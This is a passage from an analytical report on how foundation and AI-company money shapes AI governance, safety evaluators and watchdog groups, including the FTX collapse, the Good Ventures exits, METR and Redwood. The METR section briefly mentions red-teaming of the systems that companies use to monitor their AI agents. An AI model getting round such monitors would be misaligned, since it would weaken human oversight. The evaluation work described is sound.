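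The researchers found that funders' agendas had a pervasive influence on the organisations' goals, expectations and priorities for a project. The organisations contributed knowledge and a lot of labour, but their partners' and funders' goals often displaced their own. Many had expected a working product, yet only two of the 14 projects had reached deployment. For example, a food charity that needs delivery vans might agree to a project to build a demand-forecasting model because grant money is available for AI, and end up with neither the vans nor a working model.

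People often kept believing in a project after it fell short, and came to see a smaller result as valuable. They may have been right, since a failed tool can teach an organisation something about its data. But someone who lowers their expectations in this way could also give a funder an overly positive report without meaning to mislead. This is plausible but untested, because the study does not compare what the organisations believed with what they reported.

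The interviews are more useful on topics and priorities, because participants were describing changes in their own goals, but they have limits. Some of the 14 projects were still under way, so the final number of deployments may be higher. Lin, Karusala and colleagues used a framework that focuses on unequal power, and their study did not include organisations that had turned down AI projects. The participants also helped build tools, whereas AI governance groups mostly write reports and advise officials.

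Jack Lewars, the donor adviser who likened Coefficient Giving to a monopsony, offers evidence from closer to AI governance. In July 2026 he described sitting in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. This is anticipatory compliance if the answer affected the decision, but Lewars did not say whether it did, how often the question came up or which groups asked it. His essay also covered farm animal welfare and charities that promote effective giving, where Coefficient is similarly dominant, so the meetings may have had nothing to do with AI. Any sensible organisation considers how its largest funder will react to a new plan, and it would be more worrying if a group dropped a good idea without asking.

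Funders have described how applicants exaggerate their differences. More than 50 funders met in Amsterdam in June 2024 at a summit attached to MozFest, the Mozilla Foundation's festival. The European AI & Society Fund, one of the hosts, published a summary called *It's About People*. It acknowledges that grantees "often spend huge amounts of time" distinguishing themselves from organisations that do similar work, and that funders have the power to stop this.

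Some of that effort is useful, because a funder needs to know what one group offers that another can't. It is wasted when two groups that both track police use of face recognition invent different terms for it and avoid sharing data, in case a funder decides it needs only one of them. They may also avoid repeating each other's studies, so nobody catches the errors. The funders gave no figures, but they had little reason to invent a problem that reflects badly on them.

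The same summary says that civil society groups often get money to react to bad bills and company claims, but too little to develop their own proposals. A group that wants to draft a model law may therefore spend its year responding to other people's bills. It would then be changing its topic to suit funders, even though the funders in Amsterdam said they wanted the opposite.

Most of the evidence for reframing shows only that grantees have a motive to do it. When Open Philanthropy told applicants for governance grants that familiarity with its perspective on AI would probably help them, it gave even those who disagreed with it a reason to borrow its vocabulary. How many did so is unknown, but it would be fairly easy to find out by comparing groups' archived web pages from before and after a call for proposals.

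### Company money and the tobacco comparison

Before foundations became such a large presence in AI governance, people argued mostly about the influence of technology companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared these companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They took four purposes of such funding from research on tobacco and looked for parallels in technology. The purposes were to make the industry look socially responsible, to influence events and decisions at universities, to influence what individual scientists studied, and to find sympathetic academics whom the industry could use.

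They found that from 2015 to 2019, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, had at least one organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company. The exception had four heads of AI from big banks among its organisers. FAccT, a conference on the social effects of machine learning, had taken money from large technology companies every year. The two researchers also cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone".

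A tie between an organiser and a company is weak evidence that the company influenced the workshop. Much of the machine learning expertise was in those companies, so a workshop that picked its organisers purely on merit would have had many with company ties. The leaked documents are better evidence, but they concern a company's own employees more than independent academics.

Abdalla and Abdalla also acknowledge that they cannot prove the companies intended to influence anyone, because the tobacco industry's motives came to light only through lawsuits. They call the analogy imperfect, and say they chose it partly to make use of readers' gut reaction to tobacco money. That reaction could also lead readers to blame technology companies for something only tobacco companies did. Some early readers suggested that peer review would catch biased work. Abdalla and Abdalla answered that medical journals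 had peer review too, and that nobody in public health considered it sufficient protection against tobacco money.

When a watchdog group, Campaign for Accountability, criticised Google, the company used the same reasoning and questioned the work because Oracle, a competitor, had paid for it. If a funder's interests are enough to discredit a study, both sides lose most of their evidence.

Foundations usually lack a company's financial motive, but their grantees are easier to pressure. A professor who loses a Google grant usually still has a university salary, while an analyst at a small policy nonprofit that loses a foundation grant may lose their job. Abdalla and Abdalla favour severing or sharply limiting financial ties between academics and industry because they consider disclosure alone inadequate, but most nonprofits that severed their ties with foundations would have to close.

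### How strong the evidence is for each change

| Change | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing fundable topics | Archives used by Francis; interviews by Lin, Karusala and colleagues | Strong for one historical case; moderate for AI projects; weak for AI governance |
| Muting criticism | Interviews by Egeland and Pelopidas | Moderate to strong for nuclear policy; weak for AI |
| Exaggerating differences | Funders' admission, reported by the European AI & Society Fund | Moderate for public-interest groups; nobody has measured it |
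| Reframing old work | White's redrafted plan; hints that funders publish for applicants | Weak for AI, where only the motive is clear |
| Overstating results | Lowered expectations in the interviews by Lin, Karusala and colleagues | Very weak |

Lewars's testimony could be relevant to any of the first three rows, but it is among the weakest evidence because it is one person's recollection. Overstated results get a low grade because exaggeration is hard to prove in a field with so few measurable results.

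### How grantees push back

A group with several funders risks less money by criticising one of them. Suppose a group gets its whole $2 million budget from one foundation, which would normally have an 80% chance of renewing the grant. If publishing a report that criticises the foundation cut that chance to 40%, the group's expected loss would be $800,000. If five foundations each gave $400,000 and only one took offence, the expected loss would be $160,000. But if all five took offence, perhaps because they shared friends and opinions, it would be $800,000 again.

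Many think tanks already have the protection of having several donors. Estefanía Terán Valdez of On Think Tanks, a consultancy, told the Quincy Institute panel about a survey with 297 valid responses from 95 countries. Most of the think tanks got 30% or less of their income from their largest donor, though one in five got 80% or more from a single donor. Terán Valdez warned that short-term project grants limit a think tank's choice of research even when they come from several sources. A group with five one-year grants, for example, has to satisfy five program officers and has little time left for its own questions.

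Refusing money is a more drastic defence. Pelopidas's research programme in Paris, Nuclear Knowledges, accepts no money from nuclear weapons manufacturers, disarmament campaigners, or the defence ministries of nuclear-armed states, including France's. It can be this strict partly because the European Research Council has supported its work, an alternative that a group dependent on a funder it distrusts doesn't have.

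In AI, the clearest public case of refusal involves an investor. EleutherAI is a small nonprofit lab that studies how AI systems make decisions and maintains data that other researchers use to train them. Its head, Stella Biderman, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a prominent venture capitalist had promised to raise $100 million for the lab if it gave up its charitable status (*How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, 2025). That was more than 30 times its annual budget. The lab declined, although companies were hiring away its staff at three or four times their pay.

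Biderman's account also shows how hard it is to tell principle from compliance. Major foundations kept asking her how they could know that EleutherAI would not "pull an OpenAI", meaning start as a nonprofit and then become a business. Accepting the offer would have confirmed their fear and probably ended their support, so the refusal suited them too. Biderman had objected to OpenAI's secrecy before EleutherAI became a nonprofit, which is good evidence that she was not simply adopting her funders' opinion. EleutherAI also had a mix of supporters, including Open Philanthropy, Omidyar Network and two AI companies, Hugging Face and Stability AI, so no single one could easily dictate its choices.

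Refusals of foundation money are harder to find. A group that decides not to apply has nothing to announce, and one that turns down an offer may keep quiet because it might need that foundation later and other funders might see it as difficult to work with. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence of how often grantees refuse.

Some grantees do criticise their funders openly. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient, yet its article on AI safety's insularity questioned Coefficient's own circle. Its editors evidently thought the outlet could withstand any consequences. But a news outlet needs a reputation for independence, and its funder would look bad if it punished the outlet for an article. Neither is true of a four-person policy group whose grant is up for renewal next month, and it could leave the same criticism out of a report without anyone noticing.

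## What happens to grantees when a funder leaves or collapses?

A foundation has power over its grantees even if it never threatens to stop funding them, because they know that it could. AI groups have had two large losses of funding. The FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, and Good Ventures chose to stop funding several areas in 2024.

### Why the possibility is enough

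The invented policy institute from earlier spends $2 million a year and gets $1.4 million of it from one funder. If it lost that funder with $1 million in reserve, it would be short by about $117,000 a month and would run out of money in less than nine months. Finding a replacement could easily take longer. If SFF's main round in 2027 follows the 2026 timetable, an institute that learned of the loss in May 2026, just after applications closed, would wait more than sixteen months for a decision.

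A grantee's director has good reason to watch for signs of a funder's displeasure, because grants end on a fixed date and a funder can drop a grantee by not renewing, without accusing it of anything. The signs are hard to read, since a program officer who takes three weeks to reply may have doubts about the grantee or may be on holiday. A director who has been refused funding after a long delay will probably worry about the next slow reply. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains the discussion site LessWrong and an events venue in Berkeley, wrote that after six months of delays, Open Philanthropy told Lightcone "out of the blue" that it would pay only for LessWrong.

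One withdrawal can also make many other groups careful about what they say. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommendation because of the recipient's public statements. It may have had good reasons, but other grantees can't know exactly which statements would lead SFF to withdraw support, so cautious ones will avoid even some that SFF would accept.

### The fall of the FTX Future Fund

By mid-2022 the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, and it probably committed more before it closed. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million. The average AI grant was about $260,000, roughly half the average for the whole fund, so many recipients were probably small groups or individuals with little money in reserve.

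The fund's leaders resigned when FTX failed, and warned that the fund would likely be unable to honour "many committed grants". Fortune (2022) reported a few days later that the status of all the grants was unclear. A researcher who had left a job because of a promised grant might now get nothing. The $20 million includes money the fund had already paid, so those 76 recipients lost less than that in promised income. But they might also lose the money they had already received.

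The people managing a bankrupt company's remaining assets can try to recover money the company gave away before it failed, known as a clawback, and share it among the creditors. FTX's lawyers gave a court-appointed examiner a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a post that cites the work of Open Philanthropy's legal team.

Habryka pointed out in *Habryka's quick takes* that the American arm of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, moved to return all $22.5 million it had received from FTX in 2022. Someone replied to his post with an assurance that the money was already secured and that none of the charity's projects would have to contribute. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying.

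Lightcone had a harder time. It had received about $4 million from FTX and had spent almost all of it, mainly on offices, LessWrong and a forum for AI alignment researchers. It offered FTX's estate a large part of its remaining assets, but the estate refused and later sued. Lightcone eventually returned about half of what it had received and spent another 15% on legal fees, a total of roughly $2.6 million, when its annual budget had shrunk to about $3 million. Habryka also spent most of his energy for a year on the legal defence.

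If a funder turns out to be insolvent, a grantee that received three years' money at once may have to return more through clawbacks than one that received a single year's. This complicates the usual advice to get several years' money in advance, which normally makes a grantee safer because the funder can't then change its mind.

Open Philanthropy tried to fill part of the gap. It invited applications from affected grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the community around these subjects, and said it would take the benefits of stability into account. But it guaranteed no funding and planned to judge the applications by its usual standard. Holden Karnofsky, then one of its leaders, wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that Open Philanthropy would raise this standard for grants concerned with the long-term future, but did not yet know by how much.

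Open Philanthropy also declined to promise that it would cover clawbacks. Such a promise would have spared grantees a lot of worry but might have encouraged FTX's estate to sue them, because a charity with a rich guarantor can afford to pay. Open Philanthropy also refused Lightcone's request for money to return to FTX's creditors. Individual donors helped keep Lightcone going, including Vitalik Buterin and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, who gave $1 million each in 2023.

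FTX's collapse made Open Philanthropy more powerful, since many groups that could once choose between two large funders now had only one. Dustin Moskovitz later wrote that while FTX was giving, "it felt like plurality was happening", and that he became fixated on the lack of other funders after it disappeared.

### Good Ventures leaves several areas

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It did not name them. Commenters on an effective altruism forum compiled a partial list, which included wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, and digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Lightcone reported that Good Ventures would no longer pay for "rationality community building", meaning growing the community around LessWrong,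 even where it helped AI alignment researchers. Good Ventures was also reluctant to fund some right-of-centre AI policy work.

Good Ventures said it had expanded too quickly. Its leaders needed a lot of time to engage with each new area, and working on so many had "stretched us too thin". It apologised to the affected grantees and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It added that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

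Some readers doubted this and asked why research on digital minds should take up more of a donor's attention than technical AI safety. Moskovitz answered that he thought the areas were generally valuable but had drawbacks besides the expense. Work on digital minds, for example, might lead people to think that AI is dangerous only if it becomes conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He was also not yet convinced that money for insects would do more good than money for chickens, cows or pigs, and wanted someone who believed in the work to take it over.

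People still disagree about how far reputation explains the decision. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka claimed that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation. Habryka argued that a project now had to be *obviously* low-risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts admitted that the episode was one-sided, and Open Philanthropy sent a written response instead of a guest.

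A listener who commented on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, another post about the episode, objected that this left out much of what Moskovitz had written. Moskovitz had called "PR risk" too narrow a description, and had listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as things he had less of than money. He also felt responsible for what his money did, and did not want to find that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed.

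Moskovitz considered giving a large sum to an independent grantmaker so that others would make the decisions, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. In San Francisco, many people blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney he had not voted for, after a group he had funded in 2019 for unrelated work backed the candidate.

Habryka had lost funding and had long criticized Open Philanthropy, so his account of Moskovitz's motives deserves some caution. His point about exceptions is stronger because it holds whether the donor's concern is reputation, ethics or workload. Good Ventures itself said that its leaders were short of time, and if staff can't easily ask them about a borderline project, they will tend to avoid it.

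Moskovitz accepted Habryka's view that his decisions were having "a chilling effect", and wrote that he had not intended one. But he would not explain individual decisions, because he expected critics to use the details against him. His refusal is understandable after hours of hostile questions, but it leaves grantees guessing why another group lost its funding, and they may give up work that Good Ventures never objected to.

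### What the withdrawal did to grantees

A cut of less than 5% for the funder could be very large for a grantee. Rethink Priorities, a research group, had relied on Good Ventures for much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to sustain the group's insect work through 2026, but a few months after the announcement the group's other projects on these animals still had no secure funding.

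Lightcone had begun losing Good Ventures' money earlier. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* records $2.96 million over two years from 2023, of which $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything except LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. Good Ventures then stopped accepting any recommendations to fund Lightcone. Losing both Good Ventures' and FTX's money cut Lightcone's spending from $8 million a year to $3 million. In *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, Lightcone asked the public for about $2 million to keep running for another year.

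Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy apologised to grantees for the "negative surprise" and for his organisation's part in failing to anticipate it. He called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk and invited other donors to get in touch. By late 2024, his colleagues working on catastrophic risks had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from other donors in a year, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had stopped funding.

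Good Ventures has since reversed part of the decision. In October 2025 Berger announced that it was again open to funding work on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. He did not think this was a huge change, because Open Philanthropy was already finding other donors for such work. The reversal came more than a year after the withdrawal, and researchers who had taken other jobs in the meantime might not come back.

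### When politics makes foundations cautious

A foundation may also withdraw because it fears a government. Moskovitz mentioned his anxiety in 2024 about possible retribution for his political work in the United States, but he believed in the work enough to continue. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns American nonprofits in general, and little of it deals with AI.

In March 2025 the Center for Effective Philanthropy (2025), which studies how foundations treat their grantees, described some funders as "too reticent" about political threats to nonprofits, perhaps because they feared for their own institutions, but it also saw a growing number taking action. Later that year it surveyed 408 nonprofit leaders, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that nearly two-thirds had felt or expected pressure from funders to change their language. The head of one nonprofit said funders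 had encouraged her to talk about "work-force development" instead of "poverty alleviation".

The two-thirds figure combines experienced and expected pressure, so it can't show how many funders asked for changes. It is still good evidence that grantees were worried. Groups that work on rights and AI may be especially exposed to this pressure, because a study of whether hiring software rejects Black applicants can't easily avoid mentioning race.

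In a February 2026 Center for Effective Philanthropy survey of 380 nonprofit chief executives, more than 40% reported reduced foundation funding since January 2025, and almost 60% said grants had become harder to secure, according to JBizNews (2026). Political caution and competition from groups that had lost federal money may each explain some of this. One Philadelphia nonprofit leader told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) that some local foundations had been disappointingly cautious, while gifts from individuals had more than doubled.

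Other findings suggest that many foundations did not pull back. According to The NonProfit Times' *Stability, Rebalanced Risk, Changed Payouts Sought By Foundations*, the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *A Sector in Crisis* (2026) found that foundation leaders were less likely to see a significant risk to their own freedom to operate, and that 63% had formed new collaborations or partnerships with grantees. Foundations that feel safe have less excuse for not helping grantees under pressure.

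### How to leave responsibly

Three foundation employees have tried to work out what a funder owes to the people it leaves. Bell, Teleki and Vazquez (2026), in *When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?*, drew on earlier research, focus groups, interviews with funders and grantees, and their own experience. They recommend that a foundation do seven things:

- Think about the exit before entering a field, and tell grantees what might cause it.
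- Draw up a flexible timetable, and work out which grantees would suffer most.
- Communicate clearly and often, and listen to the replies.
- Build fair relationships with grantees long before leaving.
- Help grantees to survive afterwards, by strengthening their organisations from the start and reducing grants over at least a year.
- Prepare its own staff, so that grantees don't hear conflicting messages.
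- Record what happened and share the lessons.

In an interview with Grantmakers In Health, a network of health funders, Bell described how the Skillman Foundation in Detroit had stopped funding one of its areas. It reduced its grants over three years, gave more to the groups that would suffer most, and added money for needs such as fundraising and planning. It also introduced grantees to other funders.

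A similar arrangement would help the invented institute a great deal. If its $1.4 million fell by $350,000 a year, it would need two new funders giving up to $300,000 each year, instead of five at once. The departing funder would pay another $2.1 million over three years.

There is little evidence on how well such exits work. The Johnson Center for Philanthropy (2019) noted that researchers knew little about their long-term effects on grantees, and Vazquez told Grantmakers In Health that funders rarely return to measure those effects. Vazquez also recalled interviewing a grantee who praised Omidyar Network for communicating early and for its "very generous ramp down funds". But Vazquez had worked for Omidyar, so the grantee had a reason to be kind. Skillman has commissioned an outside evaluation of its exit, which should be more informative.

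The FTX Future Fund failed almost every part of the framework, but its staff had no money left to do better. A funder can give notice and make final grants only while it is solvent. The advice about preparation still applies, because grantees would have been less exposed if the fund had urged them to build reserves and find other donors. The same preparation would help just as much if a fall in AI share prices shrank a donor's wealth.

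Good Ventures had a choice, so the framework is a fairer test of its conduct. It told the affected grantees before the public, apologised, and relied on Open Philanthropy to look for other donors. But its announcement gave no timetable or terms for final grants. Without a list of the areas it was leaving, other donors and would-be founders could not easily see where money was needed. Good Ventures also admitted that its earlier plans had not allowed for the time its leaders would need. The exit grant to Lightcone was a real attempt to ease the loss of funding, although $370,000 was small for an organisation that had been spending $8 million a year.

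Open Philanthropy's record on finding replacement funders is mixed too. Habryka said its staff had discouraged him for years from working on SFF's grant process and on Lightspeed Grants, a similar programme meant to attract new donors. Another commenter thought it natural to leave such projects to Jaan Tallinn, who was already funding SFF. Moskovitz replied that he also wanted more funders and was sorry if Open Philanthropy had got in the way.

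### Why funders need to be able to leave

A funder that could never leave could not correct its funding mistakes. If a foundation with a fixed budget of $100 million renewed every grant forever, it could fund a new group only when an old one closed. By leaving areas worth 5% of its budget, it could support 25 new groups at $200,000 each. One reason Teleki gave for exits is that foundations sometimes stop one body of work to make room for another that has become more urgent.

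The freedom to leave also makes funders more willing to fund unproven groups. A program officer might risk $200,000 on a new group for a year, but would be foolish to promise it that much every year for life. And a donor who no longer believes in a project is unlikely to judge it well, so Moskovitz's wish to hand insect welfare to someone who "actually feels strongly" about it was reasonable, even though it hurt the groups involved.

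Exits are inevitable, as Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Making a Graceful Exit* puts it, and even a careful one involves hard choices. Bell and her colleagues warn that grantees who hear too early may suffer needless stress, while those who hear too late have no time to prepare. A long step-down also uses money that could fund other work. The $2.1 million that would ease the invented institute through three years could instead pay for a new group's first three years at $700,000 a year, and in a field that changes as fast as AI, the new group's work might matter more. But the institute's staff took their jobs partly because the funder encouraged the work, and they have far less money than the funder to absorb a sudden change of mind.

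## Can groups that scrutinise AI companies rely on money made from AI?

Some groups that examine AI companies are funded by shareholders in those companies. That wealth became easier to turn into grants in November 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares on the stock market. A grantee may therefore have to judge a company whose share price determines how much its funder can give.

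### Who holds the shares

Dustin Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and attended its board as a non-voting observer. He and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it, according to a New York Times article reposted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The Times valued the stake in the billions of dollars. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Bass (2026), a commentator on X, identified it as Good Ventures and gave a precise value for the stake, but these claims are unconfirmed. American private foundations must list their investments in public tax returns, so if Bass is right, Good Ventures' return for 2025 should show the shares.

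In October 2026, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, which would come to $75 billion at a company valuation of $1.5 trillion. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the fund will be a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, so the company will not be handing the money to an independent foundation. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving. It also expects to keep much of its AI safety research inside the company and has suggested that the fund might help with AI's effects on jobs. Groups that scrutinise AI companies may therefore receive little of this money.

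Groups that scrutinise AI companies are more likely to be approached by donors from Anthropic. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, though they can still choose when and to whom. Early employees could also have their donations matched three to one, so a gift of $1 million would bring charities $4 million. Roughly half the staff take part in some form of matching. Some of the cost already appears in the figures Anthropic gave prospective investors, where Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, found a non-cash charitable expense.

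Many of these new donors will want advice, and Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he has basically no idea how much Anthropic's staff will give. Coefficient already directs money from donors other than the couple. It directed more than $200 million of this in 2025, Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy.

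The OpenAI Foundation has closer ties to an AI company than any of these donors except Anthropic's own fund. It holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake Olson values at about $130 billion, and can appoint OpenAI's board. A group that takes the foundation's money and then studies OpenAI is examining a company its funder controls.

### How a share price could affect a verdict

Suppose a foundation holds $5 billion of stock in an AI company and gives away 5% of its value each year, or $250 million, including $5 million to a group that evaluates the company's models. If the group publishes a harsh report and the shares fall by 2%, the foundation loses $100 million and its yearly giving drops by $5 million. If it cuts every grant by the same 2%, the evaluator loses $100,000 a year, which is a weak reason to soften a report.

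If the evaluator finds something so serious that a government blocks the company's main product and the shares halve, the evaluator's grant would be cut by $2.5 million a year, or half. The evaluator therefore has the most to lose financially from its most important findings.

The evaluator has more to fear if the foundation's leaders resent an unfavourable report, because they could cancel the whole grant even if the shares barely moved. Whether they would resent it depends on what they want from Anthropic. Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested in the company "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. A donor who means this might welcome a harsh report, but a grantee eager to please him might then exaggerate the dangers.

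Bass argues that the evaluators around Anthropic depend financially on its growth and so cannot disrupt it. He also argues that the same wealth funds alarm about AI, which creates demand for regulation and makes Anthropic's models look more impressive. Almost any evidence fits this theory, because a mild evaluation would count as protecting the company and a severe one as spreading alarm.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that alarm about AI makes Anthropic richer, because alarm has also made the company enemies. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that President Trump's allies were attacking its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the face of AI "doomerism". Moskovitz and Tuna's shares in Anthropic can explain why the couple now have so much more to spend on AI risk, but not why they began to worry about it. Open Philanthropy started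 its grant programme on AI risk in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed.

### METR and Anthropic

Bass's main target was METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check the company's safety practices and report incidents. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access whatever its rivals did. Bass replied that the evaluator was "on Anthropic's payroll".

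METR's published list of supporters does not confirm this. Its first large funding came through the Audacious Project, which is housed at the conference organisation TED. The list also includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Astralis, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic, Good Ventures and Coefficient are not on it, although the list gives no amounts and ends with "many others".

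Some money may still reach METR from people who have gained from Anthropic. METR has received grants on SFF's recommendation, and Moskovitz is now one of SFF's donors. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's longest-standing donor, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt also invested in it, though either may have since sold his stake. METR also began inside the Alignment Research Center, for which Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022. Bass is right that METR's funders overlap with Anthropic's investors, but an early investor's gift through SFF is very different from a salary paid by the company.

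METR takes no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", according to its *Why donate?*. The rule used to be looser. Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR forgoes more money under the stricter rule now that Anthropic's staff have so much to give. Barnes said that hiring was METR's main constraint, and that fundraising limited hiring because AI companies were offering such high pay.

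METR accepts free tokens from the companies it assesses, in an amount it describes as significant. Tokens are the units AI companies use to measure and charge for the use of their models. METR could buy tokens with donors' money, but only the companies can let it see unreleased models or internal records.

METR's conduct is better evidence than its list of donors. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

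An evaluator protecting Anthropic's share price probably would not have published this. But METR was criticising Anthropic's reasoning, and Anthropic could keep selling its models. A finding that threatened to delay a major release would be a harder test of METR's independence.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a better case against Amodei's proposal, because most of its argument would hold even if METR replaced every donor. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. It works at Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley that also hosts some company staff. An accountant who had dated or lived with people at a client would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to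 withdraw under the same standard.

The comparison with accountants also weakens Bass's argument about money. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, yet investors still find audits useful, partly because the law sets standards for auditors and punishes some failures. METR is more financially independent of Anthropic than an auditor is of a client, but it has no comparable legal backing.

### Redwood Research and OpenAI

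Redwood Research received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. Eight months later OpenAI brought Redwood in to examine the Hugging Face breach. Berger told Smith that this kind of safety infrastructure "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. He added that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff and that people may not want companies to regulate themselves.

Moskovitz and Tuna had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, but the incentive this creates is unclear. A damaging report on OpenAI might raise the value of their former stake by sending customers to Anthropic, or lower it by frightening investors away from every AI company. Nobody can say in advance which would happen, so the stake is a poor basis for predicting what Redwood would conclude.

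OpenAI's own power over the investigation is a more serious concern. A company that invites an investigator can decide which records the investigator sees and whom to invite next time. Redwood's grant helps because it lets Redwood keep working without OpenAI's goodwill, whereas a small consultancy that depended on fees from AI companies would have a strong reason to keep OpenAI happy. In this case, money from one AI investor may have made scrutiny of another company more independent.

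METR published its own investigation of the same incident, so outsiders do not have to rely on one group. It has also looked for weaknesses in the internal systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their agents, by attacking those systems. Comparing its findings at the two companies is a fair way to look for bias. METR's critics would have a strong case if it described similar weaknesses as grave at OpenAI but minor at Anthropic.

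### The Washington Examiner's investigation

Three days after Bass's post, the Washington Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which reported that organisations warning about AI's possible harms had backing from Anthropic's allies. The Examiner had already investigated the Tarbell Center's journalism fellowships.

Calling Moskovitz an "ally" of Anthropic is only partly accurate, because he helped the company get started but also wants it to slow down. His support for a group shows that the group has a tie to an early Anthropic investor, but not that Anthropic chose the group's message or even knew about the grant.

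Tarbell is still more exposed than METR because it depends so heavily on Coefficient. Tarbell promises editorial independence and, as the Washington Examiner had earlier reported, says it picks fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Neither statement addresses the charge that its funder's donors have a stake in one of the companies its fellows cover. Tarbell could answer that charge by asking newsrooms to mention the Anthropic investment, as well as the grant, in stories about Anthropic or its competitors. Readers who see only Tarbell's name, or even Coefficient's, would have no reason to think of that investment.

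### Gifts without conditions

Company wealth also reaches groups that do not study AI companies but might one day want to criticise them. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 American nonprofits that will share $50 million from its People-First AI Fund, an average of about $307,000 each. They include legal aid offices, arts organisations and local newsrooms in 35 states and Washington, D.C. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's AI tools or none.

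Even an unconditional gift can create goodwill toward the donor. JustFix, one of the recipients, is exploring AI tools that could help New York renters deal with eviction. If landlords began using an OpenAI product to screen tenants, JustFix would be free to campaign against it, but its director might feel ungrateful doing so or hope for another grant. Honolulu Civil Beat, another recipient, covers Hawaii's legislature, and its editors might feel similar discomfort about covering a bill that OpenAI opposed.

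The fund's subject also matters, because it supports nonprofits that are exploring how AI can help their communities. Its announcement gives many promising examples, such as the Rural Opportunity Institute, which used AI in its back office while helping partner schools double their Medicaid revenue. A nonprofit that had documented people losing benefits because of faulty software would have been a less natural applicant, even though the rules let recipients avoid AI altogether.

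Still, the grants come with about as few conditions as a funder can set. Most of the 2026 recipients are new to the fund, so groups have less reason to please the funder in the hope of renewal than if renewals were common. A legal aid office that refused $300,000 would be turning away clients to avoid a conflict that might never arise. The objection about goodwill is plausible, but it will have little evidence behind it until someone compares what recipients and narrowly rejected applicants later say about AI legislation.

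Anthropic's research money raises a related problem. In June 2026 the company announced $200 million to help workers displaced by AI, beginning with studies of the problems that AI adoption creates. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic, DeVaan, who wanted governments to do their own research on AI's benefits and harms rather than leave it to the companies. The studies Anthropic pays for may be accurate, but the company has a say in what they cover, and it might prefer a study of retraining to one of whether firms should pay a tax when they replace workers with AI.

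### What happens if AI shares fall

Grantees usually protect themselves by finding several funders, but this works much less well if the funders' wealth rises and falls together. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) calls independent scrutiny of leading AI companies "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else.

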